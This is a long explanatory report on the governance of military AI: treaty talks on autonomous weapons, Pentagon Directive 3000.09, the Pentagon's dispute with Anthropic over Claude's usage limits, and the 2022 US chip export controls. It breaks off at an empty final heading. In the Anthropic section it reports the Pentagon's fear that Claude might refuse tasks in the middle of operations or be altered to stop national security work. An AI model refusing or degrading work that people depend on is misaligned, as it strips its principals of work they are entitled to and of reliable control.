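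Drafters could ban only weapons aimed at people, but that would permit an attack on an occupied vehicle. They could ban only weapons that use machine learning, but a crude weapon without it may be worse at avoiding civilians. Or, instead of narrowing the ban to certain weapons, they could require "meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the attack. That would allow the Phalanx if a sailor supervises it, but states would have to agree on what "meaningful" means.

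In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition took twelve years, which suggests that defining these weapons was a real difficulty and not merely an excuse. But countries still did not agree on a treaty two months later, so the lack of a definition was not the only obstacle.

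### Votes in New York

While the CCW talks went on, Austria took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on one each autumn before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
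| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The 2025 result comes from the UN General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore been very broad and roughly steady since the first vote.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to little. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in 2023, and the United States is not among them. The United States did not oppose or abstain in 2024 either, but it still resisted a treaty mandate in Geneva in 2026.

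Fifteen countries abstained that year. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye among them. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. Governments that feared a Russian attack, or were already fighting one, were less willing than most to endorse limits on a weapon they might need.

Russia has voted against the resolutions. In 2023 its delegate said the text sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). On this view, the subject belonged in Geneva.

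### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members decide by consensus, so in practice any of the 128 states can block a decision by objecting. Even if each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be only 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The actual result depends on the state least willing to accept a treaty, and extra supporters elsewhere do not change that state's position.

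Support for negotiations kept growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the review conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

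Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The main source for what happened to the proposal after that is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he relied partly on delegates' reports from a closed meeting. His account of the motives deserves some caution, but his account of how the drafts changed is specific and fits the final result.

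The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed sure what that meant. During the night the supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still provided for negotiations on "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the draft said that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

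Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Guterres's deadline for starting treaty negotiations will pass without them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, on a glass "half full or half empty". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which called only for elements of an instrument, but any member can still refuse to adopt the instrument the group produces.

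The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel among the opponents. Russia's view is defensible, since the duties of distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. But a government that sincerely held it could have accepted negotiations and argued for a text that restated existing law. Russia also defended the CCW as the right forum in 2023, then would not let it negotiate in 2026. This suggests that Russia objected to any binding rules. The American position was more consistent, and probably reflects a judgement that the weapons are worth having.

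### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

CCW members have agreed on a ban by consensus before. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them widely. Two years later, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took both agreements as models.

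Land mines had many visible victims, often farmers and children who stepped on them years after a war. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded with very few victims, though anyone can imagine losing their sight. It is harder to picture a harm specific to autonomous weapons. A drone strike causes the same injuries whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and investigators may not be able to tell which did.

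The weapons also differed in military value. Armies could already shoot the soldiers that a laser would blind, so they lost almost nothing by giving up blinding lasers. Mines were useful, but many governments thought they could manage without them. Autonomous weapons can keep working when their communications are jammed and can defend against many missiles at once, and they may become more valuable as drones multiply.

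Drafters could define the earlier weapons narrowly, so governments could see exactly what they were giving up. The laser protocol covers weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but exempts range-finders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident. The Ottawa treaty covers mines that a person sets off, but not those designed for vehicles. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes through a software update.

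The mine campaigners also changed forums. A CCW review conference in 1996 produced only restrictions, so Canada invited willing states to write a treaty outside the CCW, where no opponent had a veto. Campaigners against cluster munitions left the CCW after one failed attempt in 2006. The campaign against autonomous weapons has now stayed for three review cycles. It had stayed for two by the end of 2021, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted diplomacy, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes.

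Rosert and Sauer compared the three campaigns in 2020 and concluded that the one against autonomous weapons was unlikely to get its treaty through the CCW, because it copied earlier successes without adapting to a different kind of weapon. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by Rosert's institute in Hamburg, IFSH, their main recommendation is that states require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target, because autonomous weapons cannot be banned as a category.

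Their forecast has held up so far. It is less certain that their advice would have changed the result, because advocates have since followed much of it. The 2023 appeal called for preserving human control and for a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions, and the ICRC used the phrase "meaningful human control" again in November 2026. The CCW still produced no treaty, which suggests that the veto and the military value of the weapons are larger obstacles than the advocates' message.

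Moving the talks out of the CCW would remove the veto. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it has already held talks on autonomous weapons in New York that were open to all states. It could also consider police use, which the CCW doesn't cover because it deals only with armed conflict. Police use worries Human Rights Watch because a machine may not be able to tell a peaceful protester from a violent one.

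But the states that matter most could refuse to join such a treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. Supporters of the Ottawa route reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among states that refuse to sign, and the trade in anti-personnel mines shrank to very little. That effect weakens when governments feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving the mine treaty. The first four had abstained in the vote on autonomous weapons the year before.

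### A narrower request

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said so. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Russia did not join the statement.

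The request raised almost none of the problems that had held up the talks in Geneva. It concerned one decision, so nobody needed to define a class of weapons. Neither country had to give up a system it valued, and leaders have an obvious interest in not letting a machine make that decision. Two presidents could agree without asking 126 other governments. The danger of accidental war was also far easier to see with nuclear weapons than with drones.

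For the same reasons, the agreement changed rather little. The United States already had this policy, and the statement is not binding and has no means of verification. Its main value is that China made a public commitment that other governments can hold it to. It does not cover AI systems that warn of an attack or advise a president how to respond, although a leader who trusted a faulty warning could start a nuclear war while formally remaining in control.

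## The Pentagon, weapon reliability and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, has set rules for US autonomous weapons since November 2012, a few months before the public launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the first version. Michael Horowitz's office oversaw a rewrite that took effect in January 2023, and he called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

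Nearly all of the directive concerns whether a weapon will do what its commander expects. It does not mention human dignity, which was central to the campaigners' case in Geneva. The Pentagon has therefore accepted safety arguments about reliability for more than a decade, while ignoring arguments about dignity.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Even so, NOTUS's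 *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official cited the directive in June 2026 as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop", a statement that would mislead a senator who relied on it.

The team developing a weapon must first work out whether it counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent at a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if both use the same image-recognition software.

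Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review. So do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, such as the Phalanx gun, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Any other autonomous weapon has to go through four steps:

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
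2. Testers examine the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
3. Before troops use the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They check the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers complete a full review.
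4. Afterwards, the armed service that owns the weapon monitors it. If engineers substantially change its algorithms, or commanders want to use it in a different environment or against different targets, it needs both approvals again.

With the same software, a much larger share of a drone's attacks can be mistakes in a new environment, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of enemy tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a test range with 50 tanks and 50 trucks, it would attack about 48 vehicles, and about 1% of its attacks would be mistakes. On a road with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, it would attack about 19, and more than half of them would not be tanks.

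The directive does not ban any particular weapon, so the Pentagon could develop an autonomous weapon that hunts people if it passed the review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". Officials have to reduce the risk of mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than as far as possible, since the safest weapon would be one that never fired, which would be useless.

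Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual systems. The directive may have lasted under presidents of both parties partly because it blocked so little.

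### Whether the directive still stands

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

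Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's main order on AI in national security and called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It still required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and called for standard methods of testing them.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which the directive requires AI weapons to follow. Pentagon officials had acknowledged that projects did not always follow the guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The office in charge of the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio,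 2026). Meanwhile Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the Pentagon is hurrying to set it up.

### Why commanders listen to arguments about reliability

Horowitz attributes militaries' concern with reliability to self-interest. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider, because soldiers may die when a weapon fails. He finds the ethical objections weak where a human stays accountable, and complains that people confuse those objections with legitimate doubts about whether the weapons would work.

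Scharre agrees that armed forces are cautious. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that senior American officers mostly want humans to stay in control, because they know that AI systems get things wrong and that an enemy will do things that testing did not cover. But he thinks battlefield results will decide the matter. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. If speed wins battles, a commander may reasonably prefer a fast weapon that sometimes errs to a more reliable but slower one, and the argument from reliability would no longer persuade armed forces to hold back.

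Wanting a weapon to work also doesn't guarantee that it will. Scharre mentions the American Patriot air-defence system, which hit friendly forces in 2003, even though the army that owned it had as strong an interest as anyone in preventing that. Horowitz is defending a policy that his own office rewrote, so his confidence in the review should carry somewhat less weight, though his account of what commanders want fits Scharre's.

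The incentive is also weaker for some failures than for others. A commander will demand a fix at once if a drone turns back on its own base, but may not find out if it kills strangers in a distant village. The directive also measures mistakes mainly against what commanders intended and what the laws of war allow, so a weapon can pass every test and still do great harm if someone gives it a bad order.

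Senator Ruben Gallego, who fought in Iraq as a Marine, objects on ethical grounds to letting AI take humans out of the decision to kill. When that happens, he told NOTUS, "it becomes easier to kill people", and therefore easier to go to war. A more reliable weapon would make this worse, because its owner would risk less by using it.

Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Horowitz also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role into law. This considerably narrows his disagreement with the ethical critics, because he thinks their objections fail if a human remains responsible, and they doubt that a human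 will remain responsible without a statute.

The Senate bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the bill's AI provisions, defends them in moral terms ("Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm"), but this phrase comes from the directive. A legislator who extends an existing Pentagon rule asks for less change than one who invents a new rule. The bill's weakness is that, like the directive, it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate.

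### Leaders who trust the software too much

Horowitz worries more about the people who choose the targets than about the weapons. Commanders already use the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines classified and public information about enemy forces, and its suggestions may become more specific. People tend to rely on an algorithm more than its record justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. Soldiers in the field have training and standard procedures to counter it, but Horowitz says these don't necessarily apply to a president or a defence secretary.

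Scharre uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to show what a sceptical human can add. Petrov was a Soviet officer on watch near Moscow one night in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He knew that new systems often malfunction, and it made no sense to him that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Although he thought the odds of a real attack were about even, he correctly reported a false alarm.

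Petrov would have counted as a "human in the loop" even if he had simply believed the screen. His presence mattered because he knew something about the warning system's weaknesses, could check another source and was willing to reject the warning. A rule that only requires somebody to approve each attack doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how hard it may become for people to check targets. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Early in the war, the United States also struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. This does not show that AI chose the school, and people working from the same records could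 have made the same mistake. But staff who must approve targets at such a pace have little time to notice that a record is old. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington that September.

Directive 3000.09 would not have caught the error, because the missile presumably hit the building it was aimed at and planning software is not a weapon. The House version of the defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that covers the steps from detecting a target to striking it as itself a weapon system. Both proposals would apply an existing Pentagon procedure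 to Horowitz's main worry.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited any use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

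In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's account of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

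Trump and Hegseth went well beyond cancelling a contract. They declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. They also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. Defence contractors were barred from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

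### What Anthropic was claiming

Anthropic's limit on weapons was largely about reliability. According to Horowitz, the company thought that autonomous weapons could make sense but that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude, were not ready to run them. He thinks the company was probably right. Nobody has worked out how to test such models for uses where a mistake kills people, and he finds it hard to imagine that a weapon built on one would pass the Pentagon's review.

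Horowitz also says that, as far as he knows, the Pentagon was not asking for such a weapon, though he had left the department by then and may not know everything it wanted. He adds a technical reason to doubt that the question was urgent: an autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in remote data centres can't control it. Weapons that a human supervises continuously are an exception, because they keep a link and the directive still classes them as autonomous.

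The limit on surveillance rested on the moral and political claim that a government able to track everyone's movements and conversations has a dangerous power over its citizens, which grows more dangerous as the software improves. Testing can't settle this objection. Horowitz considers the worry legitimate, although he is thinking more of other agencies than of the Pentagon. Schneider suspects that surveillance contributed more than weapons to the breakdown, which is plausible but a guess.

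Anthropic needed different arguments for its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It could have asked the Pentagon to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons until Claude passed the department's own tests. If the Pentagon was applying its own directive, it would have given up nothing by agreeing. Anthropic could not have presented the surveillance limit that way.

### The case for each side

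The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose a president, Congress passes laws, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier could add its own conditions, the rules for American forces would depend on which company's software they were using. The conditions were also vague. Horowitz, who is sympathetic to Anthropic's position, says nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons". An officer defending a ship has no time to ask a company's lawyers whether an automatic gun counts as one.

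The Pentagon also had a practical fear that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, after soldiers had come to depend on it. The maker of an AI model can change how it behaves through training, and customers can't easily inspect the result. Trump's June memorandum addressed this fear by requiring contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops rely on.

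In Anthropic's favour, a company is ordinarily free to decide what it will sell, and the maker of a model may know its defects better than the buyer does. The government can also change what "all lawful uses" covers. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress, and Trump ordered a rewrite about three months after the ultimatum. A promise to obey the law doesn't protect a supplier who is worried about a use that is already legal or may become so.

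Anthropic also had a strong objection to the penalty. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it instead used a law it had rarely invoked. The order that contractors drop Anthropic even for civilian work is especially hard to justify as protection for military systems.

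### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March 2026 and ruled against the government in August. She called the record offered to support the government's actions "slim". She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

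Anthropic challenged the other designation in a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work.

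The doubts about reliability ended up helping the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic thought that an unpredictable model should not control weapons. The two judges suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the Pentagon did not trust was a risk in itself. Both conclusions can be true, and advocates who warn officials that a product is unreliable should expect them to question whether to buy it at all.

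Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). So at the start of December 2026, one designation was unlawful and the other was in force. The one in force was enough for the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. By then, the White House had resumed contact with Anthropic over its model Claude Mythos.

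### Persuasion, or a contest over who decides

Anthropic seems to have had little need to persuade the Pentagon that language models should not run weapons. The department had a directive that required extensive testing, and Horowitz believes that no weapon run by a language model would have passed. Better evidence about Claude's errors would have changed little, because Hegseth wanted suppliers to stop setting any conditions. He had ordered the "any lawful use" language for AI contracts in general weeks before he met Amodei.

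The dispute therefore looks mostly like a contest over who decides, and Anthropic was badly placed to win it. A supplier's refusal to sell stops a buyer only if the buyer has no other supplier. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to buy advanced models from several companies and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum as largely a response to this dispute. The government's rules on the conditions suppliers can set were stricter after Anthropic's refusal than before it.

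Persuasion may still have mattered on surveillance, because the two sides had no shared test and Anthropic needed allies who could change the law. Some appeared in Congress. The Senate's defence bill would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, and would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. These provisions resemble Anthropic's two limits, but the company's refusal may not have prompted them, since senators were also concerned about the Iran war and the coming rewrite of the directive. A statute would also answer the Pentagon's best objection, because elected legislators would set the limits. As of June 2026, the bill had cleared its committee but had not reached the Senate floor.

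## The 2022 US export controls on AI chips

In 2022, a small group of White House officials persuaded the US government to act on a forecast about AI. They believed that AI would matter greatly to national security and that computing power would decide who led in it, but they could not yet prove either claim. On 7 October, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department announced rules to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

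One of them was Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations who later became the White House special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he explained how the group succeeded. Buchanan is describing his own success, and he discloses that he now advises Anthropic and other companies, but other participants have also spoken, which can help check his account.

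### What the controls restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, issued the rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes three layers of restrictions on sales to China: advanced chips, the software and machines China would need to make its own, and the components it would need to build those machines. Exporters had to apply for a licence and could expect a refusal. For chips, BIS also used the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan could not supply the chips instead.

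Buchanan's interest in chips came from research on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Dario Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic published an influential paper on these laws in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3 followed that May. That summer, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power.

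Governments could also withhold computing power. Ideas for better software spread through published papers, but only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, could make the best chips or the machines that produce them.

### From theory to practice

Buchanan entered the White House in 2021 thinking that somebody, perhaps the president, made a decision and then it happened, but he found a long interagency process. When he made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied that he had "worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice". Buchanan agrees that the theory was the easier part, since he and others had published it in 2019 and 2020. He found the process cumbersome but thinks the decision deserved scrutiny because it would hurt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

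The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that Tarun Chhabra, who had worked with Buchanan at a Georgetown University think tank, secured cooperation from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. American diplomats tried to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own chip equipment makers. President Biden had signed off by early 2022, but talks with the allies were slow.

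Two events then made the controls more urgent. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment". Later that month the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its best chips to China. The wider rules followed in October, before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join.

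Biden had approved the controls months before the crisis, so it probably affected their timing more than the decision to impose them. The episode still looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, because a proposal was ready when the crisis came.

Like the American cities that reworded their existing letters, the officials also had precedents to build on, which Buchanan's account mostly leaves out. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, extended the foreign direct product rule to it in 2020, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines. Biden's team had instructions to work on equipment controls before he took office, and the controls on AI chips extended that plan.

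### A case that did not require belief in human-level AI

Buchanan says the controls did not depend on any assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Officials justified them by citing nuclear weapons modelling, code-breaking and other established uses of powerful chips. BIS's announcement, as summarised in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), mentioned AI but stressed supercomputers and China's military. *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a note by the law firm Wiley, also lists weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among the official reasons.

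Buchanan calls the controls "robustly good", meaning that they made sense whether or not AI became very powerful. This kind of argument helps in an interagency process because officials who disagree about AI's future can still approve the same measure. Someone who expected AGI within ten years could support the controls, and so could someone who thought AGI was science fiction but didn't want to help China design warheads.

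A policy is robust in this sense only if its benefits exceed its costs under each belief taken separately. Suppose the controls are worth 100 if AI transforms warfare and 5 if it does not, and cost 8 in lost sales and Chinese retaliation. (All three figures are invented.) An official who sees a 10% chance of transformation expects a benefit of

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5,

and approves. An official who sees no chance of it expects a benefit of 5 and should refuse. For the policy to be robust, the benefit without transformative AI would have to exceed 8.

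Buchanan says that everything in the official justification was true, but that does not show that the older military uses alone justified the controls. The United States designed its nuclear arsenal on computers far weaker than a single modern AI chip, so China's weapons designers could presumably manage without the H100. People who disagreed about AI could still agree on the controls, but only if they believed that the United States should hold China back and could enforce the rules.

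Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks China's army will get the computing power it needs despite the controls, and that they are really about economic competition. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has confirmed that the aim was broader than weapons modelling. He says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced AI "was going to transform basically everything". In 2022 he ran a planning exercise on an AI race with China that considered the possible arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

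It would be too strong to call the legal justification a lie, because Sullivan had made the broader aim public. Three weeks before the rules came out, he said in a speech that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* quotes the passage. Officials seem to have put their most widely acceptable reasons in the legal justification, though some of them cared more about a forecast that fewer colleagues shared.

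### What Buchanan thinks wins a policy fight

"You shouldn't win policy fights based on passion," Buchanan told ChinaTalk. "You should bring some data." He thinks technical knowledge is especially valuable on subjects like chips, because the supply chain is complicated and few officials understand it. He believes he rose in the White House because he could explain AI clearly to people who had many other issues to manage, not because he knew the most about it.

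However, Buchanan also says that he couldn't prove his main ideas to anyone in 2021. The data he recommends could show which companies made a particular machine and whether China had another supplier, but not whether AI would transform national security. The group combined an unproven forecast with supply-chain facts that a sceptical colleague could check, and those facts showed that the policy was feasible.

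The group also had what Buchanan calls "top cover", or protection from senior people. Sullivan listened to them while Afghanistan, Ukraine and COVID-19 took up most of the government's attention. Sullivan gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*. He created a new directorate for technology and national security, and credits staff who had "no trouble banging on my door" about long-term work such as chip controls. The city employees whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked also put their leaders' priorities first.

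But Sullivan and Biden may not have needed much persuading. Sullivan says he took office convinced that China wanted to overtake the United States in technology. Biden asked for narrow controls, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China, according to four people who spoke to The Wire China. Buchanan's group seems to have persuaded them that chips were the right place to compete, which was an easier task than persuading them to compete at all.

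### Lobbying

Buchanan concedes that lobbying plays a large part in US government decisions and can corrode national security, but he thinks his side mostly resisted it. He says Nvidia and other large companies disliked the controls, "but the policy stuck".

Some companies lobbied more effectively than others. The three largest American makers of chip equipment cooperated with officials, convinced many of them that narrowly targeted rules would be enough, and continued to do a great deal of business in China. Nvidia opposed the controls more broadly. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former senior Commerce official told The Wire China, adding that a different approach might have given the company more say over where the line went. Nvidia representatives privately told officials that supporters of the controls were dumb or uninformed, according to five people.

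Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in the matter, argued that commercial chips were no more dangerous than airliners or pickup trucks, which the United States did not control, and that the restrictions enriched Huawei by removing its American competition. The second point is more serious, because a Chinese chip industry that grew while the controls kept American competitors out could eventually make those controls useless. Michael Horowitz, who worked on a later chip rule at the Pentagon, accepts part of this argument. He told The Wire China that selling more chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, while restricting them more tightly leaves markets open to Chinese companies.

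### What the first version missed

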